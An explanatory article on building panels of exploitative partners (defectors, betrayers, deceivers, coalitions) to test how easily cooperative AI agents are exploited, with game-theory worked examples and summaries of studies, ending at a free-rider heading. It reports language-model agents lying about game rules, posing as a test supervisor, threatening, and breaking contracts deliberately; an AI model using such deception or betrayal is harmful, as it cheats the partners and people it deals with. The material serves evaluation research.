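# Designing panels of exploitative partners to test cooperative AI agents

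## What an exploiter panel is and what it measures

An exploiter panel is a fixed set of partners used to test whether an AI agent's willingness to cooperate makes it easy to exploit. The agent being evaluated, called the tested agent, plays a game or negotiates with each partner in turn. Most of the partners are exploiters, designed to gain at the tested agent's expense by refusing to cooperate, benefiting from others' work without contributing, extorting or bluffing. The method is part of cooperative AI, a research field that studies how AI systems can reach mutually beneficial outcomes when their interests, or those of the people they act for, only partly coincide.

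The simplest test of cooperation has an agent play with copies of itself, but this doesn't show whether other partners can exploit it. An agent that always cooperates gets a perfect score, since every copy helps every other. Against a partner that never cooperates, the same agent gives everything away and receives nothing. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case with language models. In its game Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins, which are worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. Models trained to maximise the two players' joint reward earned 49.9 points a round with each other, almost the maximum. Against models trained to maximise only their own reward, they earned 17.5, while their opponents earned 50.6.

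### One game and three reference agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Axelrod points out in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. In the repeated version, the same two players meet for many rounds and remember what happened, so a player can respond to a defection in one round by defecting in the next.

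Three very simple strategies serve as reference agents, that is, frozen agents whose behaviour evaluators know completely and can use to check a test. Two of them, always cooperate and always defect, do what their names say. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies its partner's last move. In a match of ten rounds, with the number of rounds known to both sides, the strategy named at the left of each row earns these totals:

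| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Tit-for-tat scores 0 against a defector's 5 in the first round. Both then defect for the remaining nine rounds, earning 1 point each per round, which gives the totals of 9 and 14.

Self-play is a game in which every player is a copy of the tested agent. Always cooperate and tit-for-tat both score 30 in self-play, and they look identical however many matches an evaluator runs, because neither ever faces a defection. A single match against always defect is enough to distinguish them, because the defector scores 50 points against always cooperate and 14 against tit-for-tat.

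### Why unconditional cooperation is the wrong target

In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a description of research it would like to fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation tells applicants that cooperativeness "should be distinguished from pure altruism". It reasons that few people would deploy an agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, so it looks for propensities that lead to mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present. *Cooperative Agents*, part of the Foundation's teaching curriculum, likewise argues that most people and companies would prefer an assistant that protects their interests to one that always puts the common good first.

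The table counts against this position if we compare total points in a single match. Always cooperate and always defect earn 50 points between them, while tit-for-tat and always defect earn 23, so the exploited altruist does more good by that measure. But this comparison holds the partner's strategy fixed. A partner that can choose its strategy earns 50 points against always cooperate by defecting throughout and 30 by cooperating throughout, so it does better by defecting. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 14 by defecting throughout and 30 by cooperating throughout. Retaliation therefore lowers the combined score with a partner that will defect regardless, but it makes cooperation the better policy for a partner that responds to incentives.

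The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, lists exploitability among the properties worth measuring in an agent, along with whether the agent protects itself or penalises those who exploit it. Tilli argues that toy experiments with current language models are weak evidence about advanced agents in real settings, because the models react strongly to framing, were probably trained on text about the classic games, and may recognise that they are being tested. The prisoner's dilemma is useful for making definitions exact, but a panel meant to support a claim about a deployed agent needs tasks closer to the ones the agent will perform.

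### The quantities

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent. In the ten-round match, the best response to always cooperate is always defect, which earns 50. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate, which earns 32.

An agent's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. Here it is 10 points, since a player who always defects gets at least 1 point a round, and no player can earn more than that against a partner who always defects. An agent that always cooperates can earn 10 points less than this. Tit-for-tat never earns less than 9, so it risks only one point by cooperating on the first move.

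The exploiter's gain is what an exploiter earns against the tested agent, minus what a copy of that agent would earn in the exploiter's place. Always defect has a gain of 50 − 30 = 20 against always cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, its gain is 14 − 30 = −16, so it would have earned more by playing tit-for-tat itself. The subtraction matters because a partner can score highly without exploiting the agent, as when two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each.

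*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) applied this comparison to a much more complex game, a variant of Diplomacy in which seven countries earn points for each supply centre they hold beyond the number of military units they keep. Countries therefore benefit from disarming if their neighbours disarm too. The exploiter played like a peaceful GPT-4 agent until the other countries had few units left or three in-game years had passed, then switched to a conquering policy, and disarmed again near the end to collect its points. When copies of the same model played each other, GPT-4 agents achieved the highest welfare of the models tested. But a single exploiter could still benefit by exploiting the language-model agents, which kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had attacked. The size of the gain is uncertain because the team ran only one exploitation game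 for each set of exploiters.

The exploiter's gain measures only the partner's profit, and the victim can lose far more than that. In Trust-and-Split, the self-interested models earned 50.6 against the cooperators, only 0.7 more than a cooperator's copy would have earned in their place, but the cooperators' own earnings fell by 32.4. Much of what the victim loses goes to nobody, because greedy proposals in that game leave coins with the player who values them less. An evaluator who looked only at the gain would judge the cooperators nearly safe, so evaluators also need to report the tested agent's own score.

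Exploitability is the largest exploiter's gain that any strategy could achieve. For a two-player game in which both seats have the same payoffs, write *u*(*σ*, *π*) for what strategy *σ* earns against the tested agent *π*. Then

*E*(*π*) = max over all *σ* of [*u*(*σ*, *π*) − *u*(*π*, *π*)].

The value is 20 for always cooperate and 32 − 30 = 2 for tit-for-tat. It is 0 for always defect, against which nobody can earn more than 10. A panel therefore also needs control partners that are willing to cooperate, to identify agents that are safe only because they refuse everyone. For games with more players, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) defines exploitability as the average, over players, of what each gains by deviating while all the others keep to the tested policy. In a symmetric game where one side's winnings are the other's losses, two copies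 of an agent average zero against each other, so there is nothing to subtract. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines exploitability as the amount by which a best-responding opponent beats the agent.

A small change in a game's rules can change these numbers. Tit-for-tat's exploitability of 2 comes entirely from players knowing which round is last. If each round leads to another with a probability of at least two thirds, no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation, so tit-for-tat's exploitability is 0. Some language models do defect when they know a round is the last. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told models in advance how many rounds they would play. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more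 than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth.

### Why evaluators use a fixed panel

Testing strategies against a fixed field goes back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first, in which entrants, mostly game theorists, submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat had the highest average score. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the second, in which 62 entrants competed knowing that result, and tit-for-tat won again. Its victories depended on which other programs were entered. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) notes that two of the less cooperative programs largely settled the order of the eight that were never first to defect. Knight, Campbell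 and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the second tournament 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. When they enlarged the field to 272 strategies, the best of the original entries, which was not tit-for-tat, came sixteenth.

An exploiter panel also uses a fixed field of partners, but it measures which of them profit from the agent and how. Ideally, an evaluator would compute exploitability directly. This is easy for a deterministic agent in the ten-round game, because there are only 1,024 sequences of moves to try against it, but an evaluator can't try every possible message against an agent that reads free text. The evaluator can instead train an exploiter against a frozen copy of the agent, but then every new agent requires a new training run. Lanctot and colleagues did this for 43 rock-paper-scissors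 programs, running eight learners against each one for millions of episodes. For most of their later measurements, they used the 43 programs as the exploiters, which took far less computation and found, on average, about three quarters of the exploitability that the trained exploiters had found.

A small panel can also be informative. Axelrod chose five programs from the second tournament as representative, and Knight and colleagues found that scores against those five accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in overall average score. This is good evidence that a few opponents can stand in for a large field when the aim is to predict an average. It is little evidence about the worst case, because an exploiter that matters to only one agent in fifty barely changes an average.

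Because the partners stay the same, evaluators can repeat the test and compare agents or successive versions of one agent. Affonso's data show why results are harder to compare when partners differ. Across 25 language models, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. But sixteen of the models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another as well as scripted strategies, while the nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the scripted strategies. Some of the spread could therefore come from differences in the partners.

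Splitting the results by the partner's previous move largely removes that doubt in this case. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 2.1 per cent of rounds after its partner had cooperated and 1.0 per cent after a defection, so kinder partners would hardly have changed its score. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 per cent of rounds after cooperation and 4.5 per cent after defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. Llama 3.3 70B had the oddest profile, cooperating in 14.3 per cent of rounds after cooperation and 22.2 per cent after defection, so a partner that noticed the pattern could defect to elicit cooperation. Scripted partners make this sort of diagnosis easier because the evaluator knows exactly what the agent was responding to. However, such simple partners may not challenge a capable agent. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that language models did as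 well as or better than the best classical strategies in a tournament against 240 of them.

A fixed panel finds only the weaknesses its members probe. Suppose that a panel for the ten-round game consists of always cooperate and always defect. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperate gains 0 and always defect gains −16, so the evaluator concludes that no partner can gain by exploiting tit-for-tat. But a partner that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects would have gained 2. The result from a set of constructed exploiters is therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) presents its results for Diplomacy agents as lower bounds.

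When agents communicate in language, the exploiter missing from a panel can be harder to anticipate. Piche and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The models played Trust-and-Split, a game in which a hand of rock, paper or scissors decides which player values the coins more. The small model began to profit after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to claim the coins by asserting that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with it. A scripted partner that only demanded every coin would not have revealed this weakness.

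## Listing the ways a partner could exploit the agent

Evaluators are more likely to anticipate a trick like the false claim about scissors if they list what partners could do in the agent's real deployment. Each row of this threat list describes one way a partner could gain from the agent or damage it. Evaluators should write the list before choosing partners. If they start from well-known strategies in game theory, they will test for the threats those strategies happen to represent and may never notice the others.

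### Questions about the deployment

The list depends most on what the agent controls. An agent that only recommends purchases can waste its owner's time, but one that pays deposits can lose money for good. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation can't reverse a commitment to another organisation on its own. It has to rely on the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the courts, all of which are much slower than the agents.

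Evaluators should then ask what partners can observe and say. A supplier that sees only the agent's orders can still learn which prices the agent accepts. If the supplier can also send free text, it can lie about its costs, invent a deadline or threaten to stop delivering. What the agent can check matters just as much, since a lie it can easily expose is a small threat.

If partners never meet the agent again, it can't retaliate against them, but they can't build up its trust and then abuse it. Repeated meetings make both possible, unless a partner can return under a new name without its record. The ways to exploit the agent also depend on the number of partners. A single partner can't form a coalition, and in a large group it may be hard to tell who isn't contributing.

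Finally, partners differ in whether they want to profit or to harm the agent. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a partner that wants profit has no reason to defect throughout against tit-for-tat, since it would earn more by cooperating. But constant defection cuts tit-for-tat's score from 30 to 9, so a competitor that wants to damage the agent might accept a lower score itself.

### Seven levers

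Sorting the threats by lever, meaning what the partner does to get its way, works better than sorting them by wording, because the same lie can be phrased in many ways.

- Withholding a contribution: the partner takes the benefits of joint work without doing its share.
- Making cooperation conditional on an unfair share: the partner cooperates only while it gets more than the agent does.
- Misreporting private information: the partner lies about something the agent can't see, such as its costs or whether it has finished a job.
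- Threatening: the partner promises to do damage unless the agent gives way.
- Moving first: the partner commits itself early, so that the agent has only poor options left.
- Betraying after trust is built: the partner cooperates while little is at stake and defects when the stakes are highest, which Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal.
- Acting as a coalition: several partners coordinate against the agent, or one operator poses as several.

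A partner can combine tactics. For example, a supplier might overstate its costs and then threaten to walk away unless the agent covers them.

### Six uncooperative behaviours in a shared fishery

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) has the most developed published list of this kind for language-model agents, with six behaviours. In greedy exploitation, an agent takes more than its fair share, often behind polite language. In strategic deception, it makes promises it plans to break. A threatening agent pushes others into giving up resources, and a punishing agent harms rule-breakers or competitors even when it loses by doing so. An agent seeking first-mover advantage acts early to leave the others with worse choices. In panic buying, an agent grabs resources because it fears others will do so first.

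The team tested these behaviours in GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues built to study how language models share a resource (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024). In its fishery version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, the simulation reveals everyone's catch, and the agents discuss it. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the limit of 100. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

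Suppose four agents agree to catch 10 tons each a month. The lake refills every time, and each agent ends the year with 120 tons. If one of them takes 25 tons a month instead, the lake starts the next three months with 90, 70 and 30 tons, and the last 30 can't cover the 55 tons that the agents want. Even if the greedy agent gets all 30, it ends with 105 tons, less than it would have caught by keeping the agreement.

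Kulshreshtha and colleagues made one agent in each group of four uncooperative, using a pipeline run by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A generator writes five plans for the whole year, each specifying what the agent will say and take every month and what will trigger a change in its behaviour. A verifier discards plans that break the game's rules or don't fit the intended behaviour. A scorer rates the remaining plans on fidelity to the behaviour, payoff, difficulty of detection and persuasiveness, and picks the one with the highest average. The pipeline turns that plan into instructions for the agent. After each month, a refiner makes small changes to the rest of the plan in response to what the other agents have said and done.

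Without an uncooperative agent, groups of GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini agents kept the resource going for all 12 rounds in every run. With one, the resource lasted an average of 6.0 rounds for GPT-5-mini and 5.2 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the paper reports collapse within 1 to 7 rounds. Only these two models had a perfect baseline. Groups of Mistral-7B agents collapsed after one round with or without an uncooperative agent, so we can't learn anything about exploitation from their collapse.

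First-mover advantage destroyed the fishery fastest, followed by greedy exploitation, threat, panic buying, strategic deception and punishment. Punishment did the least damage because the punishing agent waits for someone else to break its rule, but that rule can be unfair. In a sample plan, the agent punishes anyone who takes more than 8 units, although everyone could safely take 10.

To check that the agents behaved as intended, three annotators divided up 30 fishery conversations, five for each behaviour. They found the intended behaviour in 29. The paper's text describes the one failure as a panic-buying run, but its table lists it as a deception run. This check doesn't show whether the behaviour benefited the uncooperative agent. The paper reports the average catch per agent, which mixes the uncooperative agent with its victims. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average was 47.7 units, with an inequality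 score (the Gini coefficient) of 0.3. If the three victims caught equal amounts, these figures imply that the uncooperative agent caught about 105 units, against 120 for an agent in a fully cooperative group. The estimate is rough because it combines averages over all six behaviours, some of which may have benefited the agent. But it suggests that these agents mostly did harm, and an evaluator looking for exploits that benefit the exploiter would need to record what each uncooperative agent gained.

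The team also removed parts of the pipeline to see which ones mattered, using a score called system health that combines survival, catch, inequality and overuse. A fully cooperative group scored 100. A single generated plan lowered this to 51.1, adding the scorer lowered it to 27.0, and adding both the scorer and the verifier lowered it to 23.0. The generator, scorer and refiner without the verifier lowered it to 18.7, and the full pipeline lowered it to 16.1. Of the later steps, the scorer added the most damage. Because the single plan did only about half of the possible damage, an evaluator who writes one plausible plan for an exploiter may badly underestimate the threat.

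An earlier experiment supports this. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents and told it to maximise its own profit, but gave it no plan. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell only from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and in one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

The health scores are better for ranking versions of the pipeline than for comparing models. The published figures fit the formula only if one divides each measure by its largest value among the conditions compared, so the worst condition automatically scores zero for inequality and overuse. As a result, Mistral-7B scores 40.0 with a resource that lasted one round, while GPT-5-mini scores 23.2 with one that lasted six.

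### What the six behaviours leave out

The most obvious gap is coalitions, since only one agent in each group is uncooperative. Extortion appears only in the crude form of threats, and betrayal after a period of trust only as a way to carry out a deception. All the agents have the same powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) identifies this as a gap in GovSim and other simulations of language-model agents, and its own simulation gives one agent the right to take everything left in the shared pool. A real agent may well depend on a partner with this sort of power, such as the only supplier of a part it needs.

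The fishery also makes lies easy to expose, because at the end of each month every agent learns what the others caught. In many deployments, the agent finds out about a lie much later or never. But agents in the fishery can't leave or exclude a cheat, whereas a buyer can usually find another seller.

Two of the behaviours may not belong on a list of exploiters. Tit-for-tat punishes defection, and an agent that did the same would be protecting itself. Panic buying is defined by its motive, and a partner could grab the same resources out of greed. If an evaluator lists motives and methods of exploitation together, two rows may describe the same moves while another method is left out. It is better to record motives in a separate column.

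### A purchasing agent and its suppliers

One example is an agent that buys stock for a shop. It places orders every month with several suppliers, negotiates in free text and pays in advance. Agents like this are close to being deployed. Reid and colleagues note that agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, although people still represent the suppliers. Applying the seven levers to the shop's agent gives the following list.

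| Lever and example | Partner's motive | Observable sign | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a contribution: ships 65 of every 100 units paid for | Profit | The count on arrival is short | About a third of the value of each order |
| Conditional cooperation: delivers on time only after the agent accepts its highest price | Steady extra profit | Delays follow the agent's refusals | A higher price on every order |
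| Misreporting: describes defective stock as sound | Profit | Customers return goods weeks later | Refunds and lost customers |
| Threatening: says it will stop deliveries before the busiest season | Profit, or harm if a rival controls the supplier | Demands arrive when stock is low | A price rise or empty shelves |
| Moving first: makes a high offer that expires before other suppliers can answer | Profit | An unusually short deadline | Overpayment and missed offers |
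| Betrayal after trust: fills small orders, then keeps the payment for a large one | One large profit | A sudden push for a bigger order or more money in advance | The whole payment |
| Coalition: suppliers take turns to submit the lowest of several high quotes | Shared profit | Winners rotate and prices rise together | Overpayment with no honest quote for comparison |

Experiments can help fill in the last two columns. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) had 18 language models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 were fraudulent. Some charged membership fees, promised discounts that never came or created false urgency, and an agent could detect them from the conversation before making a deal. Others shipped 60 to 70 per cent of the order or sent defective goods, and behaved like honest suppliers until the agent had paid. An agent that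 bought the same product from several suppliers couldn't tell from the returns which of them had sent the defective goods.

Defective goods accounted for 53.4 per cent of the money that went to fraudulent suppliers, and short shipments came second. Agents paid the membership-fee scam only three times in all 90 runs. Dealing with the same supplier again did little to protect the agents. Of their 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the agent dealt with at least twice.

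A supplier may cheat a buyer without having planned to from the start. In the contract games of *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), suppliers run by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol broke their agreements with a cooperative customer in up to 42 per cent of games. One Claude Opus 5 supplier did so deliberately once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. The betrayal row therefore includes, as a warning sign, that the risk rises when the buyer still owes less than the supplier must spend to finish the work.

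For the coalition row, evaluators can borrow from human procurement. The OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025) define bid rigging as what happens when companies that should be competing conspire to raise prices or lower quality. The warning signs include companies that take turns winning, bids that contain identical mistakes and winners that subcontract work to the losers. The OECD cautions that these signs aren't proof, since a high bid may reflect a different estimate of the cost. A panel should therefore include an honest control partner that shows some of the same signs, to catch an agent that treats every suspicious pattern as fraud.

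### Ranking the rows

A simple way to rank the rows is to multiply three estimates: the chance that a partner will use the lever, the loss on each order, and the number of orders before the agent stops dealing with that partner. If the shop's usual order costs $10,000, a supplier that ships 35 per cent less than ordered costs it $3,500 an order, or $21,000 if the agent takes six orders to react. With a one in ten chance of meeting such a supplier, the expected loss is $2,100. A one in fifty chance that a supplier disappears with a $50,000 payment gives an expected loss of $1,000. The short shipments rank higher, but the betrayal row should also stay near the top if losing $50,000 would bankrupt the shop.

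The estimates should count only losses beyond those that occur with honest partners. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between language models. The models reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of them but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The delay reduced the value available from trade by 21 to 34 per cent. If a supplier drags out negotiations, part of the resulting loss would therefore have occurred with an honest supplier too.

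The number of orders is the hardest of the three to estimate because it depends on the agent the panel is meant to test. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, most models avoided serious losses to a partner that defected immediately, but Claude Opus 5 was slow to break off as the supplier. A short pilot with one or two partners can give a first estimate.

Evaluators shouldn't copy a severity order from another environment. Deception is among the slowest behaviours to destroy the fishery, yet concealed defects cause the largest losses in the online shops. A likely reason is that the fishery reveals every catch within the month, while the shops never reveal who sent the bad goods. In the 2026 version of their paper, Kulshreshtha and colleagues also asked a language model to identify the uncooperative agent from the conversation. It easily picked out threats and greed but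 mostly missed deception and panic buying. Greed was easy to spot partly because the instructions told the greedy agent to be openly selfish, contrary to the paper's own definition. Still, a behaviour that does little damage each month can do the most damage overall if nobody notices it.

### Threats that need another kind of test

A threat belongs in the panel if a partner could carry it out using the moves and messages that the deployment allows, and if the damage would show in the agent's score. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists some threats that fail the first condition, such as stolen access tokens and compromised software components, because they require someone to break into the system around the agent. Those belong in a security test. Fake identities need both a panel, to check whether the agent trusts a supplier with invented references, and a test of the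 marketplace, to check whether one operator can register under fifty names.

Collusion that includes the tested agent fails the second condition. Reid and colleagues describe pricing agents that each learn, without communicating, that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises. Prices settle at a high level, and the agents' owners profit at customers' expense. The tested agent would score well on a panel that measures its losses, so evaluators need a separate test that simulates the market and measures the effect on customers.

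Some tactics belong in the panel but are too numerous or too strange to list. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote an opponent's instructions and kept the versions that earned the most against a fixed model. In one game, two players divided 100 points and each had costs of 30, so a deal left 40 points of profit to share. Either player could refuse and get zero. Before this search, the opponents averaged 20 to 22 points of profit against the six models tested. Afterwards they averaged between 39.1 and 65.0. Against five of the models they averaged more than 40, so those models lost points on deals they could have refused. One opponent increased its profit by giving a false explanation of how the game calculated profit. In an auction, another posed as the test's supervisor and announced that any bid above 3 would count as zero.

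Both tricks would count as misreporting if that lever includes lies about the rules, but few evaluators would have thought of either. A scripted partner can cover misreporting with a few typical lies. To look for unexpected ones, the evaluator needs a learned exploiter, a partner trained against a frozen copy of the tested agent.

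## Choosing defectors and free riders

Most partners in a panel can be much simpler than a trained exploiter. The easiest to build are defectors, which withhold cooperation from a single partner, and free riders, which withhold it from a group. In the purchasing agent's threat list, they correspond to the supplier that ships short and the supplier that disappears with a large payment.

### The unconditional defector

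The unconditional defector is the always-defect strategy from the earlier table, which beat always cooperate by 50 points to 0 and tit-for-tat by 14 to 9. Both players' scores depend only on how often the tested agent cooperates. Each time it cooperates, the agent gets 0 points instead of 1, and the defector gets 5 instead of 1. If the agent cooperates in *k* of the ten rounds, it earns 10 − *k* points and the defector earns 10 + 4*k*.

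The agent's score therefore measures how many rounds it wasted on a partner that never cooperates. The exploiter's gain is less informative here. If the agent earns 30 in self-play, the defector's gain is positive only when the agent cooperates in at least six rounds. An agent that stops cooperating after five rounds loses half of what it could have earned, yet the defector's gain is zero.

Many recent models will pass this test, some only because they defect by default. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that all six models it tested defected in social dilemmas played only once. A pass therefore means little unless the agent is also tested with a control partner. The test is still worth running because it requires few resources and some agents fail it, such as the models that Piche and colleagues trained to maximise joint reward.

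### Defectors that cooperate some of the time

A plain defector catches agents that never retaliate, but it misses weaknesses in some agents that do. Two examples are tit-for-two-tats and go-by-majority, which both cooperate in the first round. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. Go-by-majority cooperates as long as its partner has cooperated in at least half of the rounds so far.

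The table gives the exploiter's gain for four kinds of defector over ten rounds. The last-round defector cooperates nine times and then defects. The random defector has a 30 per cent chance of defecting in each round, so its figures are averages. The betrayer cooperates for five rounds and defects for the other five. All four tested agents earn 30 in self-play.

| Tested agent | Unconditional defector | Last-round defector | Random defector | Betrayer |
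|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | −16 | 2 | −2.9 | −6 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | −12 | 2 | 3.6 | −2 |
| Go-by-majority | −16 | 2 | 2.0 | 10 |

The last-round defector, which is the best response to tit-for-tat, beats all four agents by 32 points to 27. An agent can avoid the loss only by defecting in the last round too, but then two copies of it would earn 28 each instead of 30. And if both players expect a defection in round ten, they have nothing to lose by defecting in round nine, and so on back to the first round. It may therefore be reasonable for an agent to keep cooperating and let the defector gain 2 points over full cooperation. This becomes a serious weakness when the last round is worth more than the others. If its payoffs were ten times larger, the defector would gain 20.

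Evaluators should run a partner that defects at the end of a match both with a known last round and without one. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), a prisoner's dilemma match continues after each round with probability *δ*, so it lasts 1/(1 − *δ*) rounds on average and the partner can't time its defection for the end. The tested agent may also defect at the end. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent retaliated when the experimenters made its opponent defect in round six, then forgave the opponent once it made amends. In the final round, the agent switched to the move that maximised its own profit.

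The random defector exposes leniency. It earns an average of 33.6 against tit-for-two-tats, which earns 22.2, because tit-for-two-tats does not punish isolated defections. Some language models have reasoned in a similarly lenient way. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes an OpenAI model that had seen its opponent cooperate three times and defect once, and chose to cooperate again to build trust. This is only one decision, but a partner that defected every fourth round could exploit such a policy.

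Leniency is useful, however, when partners make mistakes. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of the small model Gemma-3-12B play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, and reversed each chosen move with 10 per cent probability. After both players had defected, agents with no instruction to be kind or deceptive returned to cooperation 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent with them. A panel with a random defector should therefore include a control partner that intends to cooperate but occasionally defects by mistake. If the two defect equally often and can't send messages, the tested agent can't tell them apart. The random defector should defect much more often than honest partners make mistakes in the deployment.

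The betrayer exposes agents that give too much weight to a good record. Go-by-majority looks as safe as tit-for-tat against the unconditional defector, but it loses to the betrayer 15 points to 40, because the betrayer's five early cooperations keep its record above one half until the match ends. Tit-for-tat responds only to the last move, so a good record does not delay its retaliation. A partner that cooperates with tit-for-tat for *m* rounds and then defects earns 14 + 2*m*, which exceeds the 30 points for cooperating throughout only when *m* is 9.

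*In Trust We Survive* (2026) used a partner of this kind, called Delayed-Defect, to test whether a learning agent's trust could be exploited. The agent lost some rounds and then cooperated less. But the matches lasted 500 rounds, so even ten lost rounds would hardly affect its total score. Short matches that vary the round in which the partner starts defecting would be a harder test.

### Betrayal in Welfare Diplomacy

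A betrayer that switches at a fixed round may strike when its victim can respond effectively. The exploiter in Welfare Diplomacy (Mukobi et al., 2023) instead waited until the other players were weak. It is the most fully developed example of a partner that builds trust and then betrays it.

In this variant of Diplomacy, seven players, each running a European country, earn welfare points by holding many of the map's 34 supply centres while keeping few military units. Each player tries to maximise its own points, and there is no single winner. In spring and autumn, players exchange messages and move their units. In winter, they can build or disband units before they collect their points, but disbanding units leaves their centres open to capture. In most of the experiments, a game lasted ten in-game years.

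The exploiter switched from peaceful GPT-4 play to conquest as soon as the other players had ten or fewer units between them or three years had passed. To conquer, it used a policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to play ordinary Diplomacy without messages. It went back to the GPT-4 agent and disarmed once an exploiter had captured more than ten centres or only two years remained. The team had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well.

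Peaceful players aren't necessarily easy to exploit in this game. Mukobi and colleagues proved that on a simplified map with at least six players, it can be an equilibrium for everyone to disarm early, because the others can rebuild and seize the centres of anyone who cheats. The exception is disarming exactly two years before the final year, which can leave too little time to retaliate, as in the last-round problem.

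To measure exploitability by one or two players, the team used this formula:

*E*(*π*, 𝒞) = max over *C* in 𝒞 of min over *i* in *C* of [*u*ᵢ(exploiters in *C*, *π* elsewhere) − *u*ᵢ(*π* everywhere)].

Here *π* is the tested policy, 𝒞 is the list of coalitions tried, and *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s total of welfare points. The formula finds the smallest gain by any member of each coalition *C*, then takes the largest of these values. If one pair of exploiters gains 9 and 1 points and another pair gains 3 and 3, the pairs score 1 and 3, so the result is 3, even though the first pair gained more in total.

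Two exploiters together conquered more of the map than the successful single exploiter did, but scored lower because they had to share the centres and the formula counted only the less successful of them. The team also didn't design them to work together, and deliberately chose pairs that didn't border each other. The lower score is therefore no evidence that the agents resisted two exploiters better than one, and the agents may well have lost more to the pair.

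The single exploiter played one game from each of five starting positions, while the baseline for each position was the average of five self-play games. Taking the largest of five single-game gains tends to select a lucky game, so the estimate could exceed the exploiter's average gain. More games would have been expensive, since most games used more than three million prompt tokens.

The transcripts are clearer evidence than the scores because they show how the agents failed. England had no units left and had lost a home centre to Germany, but it still described Germany as "prioritizing welfare and upholding non-aggression pacts". Austria noticed Germany's aggression but still planned to disband its only unit. An evaluator should therefore check separately whether an agent notices a betrayal and whether it responds.

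These results are dated, since the best models in the experiment were GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) put the newer Gemma-4-31B in all seven seats for four-year games. The agents achieved high welfare with little conflict when they all wrote in English, but the experiment had no exploiter, so it didn't test whether newer models defend themselves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports newer models attacking others in ordinary Diplomacy. Kimi-K2 planned and carried out an invasion of a weaker model that had kept all its agreements. In another game, o3 won concessions from Kimi-K2 and then eliminated it. Ordinary Diplomacy rewards conquest, so these games don't show that the same models would betray others for welfare points. But an evaluator who repeats the 2023 experiment should try a prompted exploiter again.

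### Free riders in a public goods game

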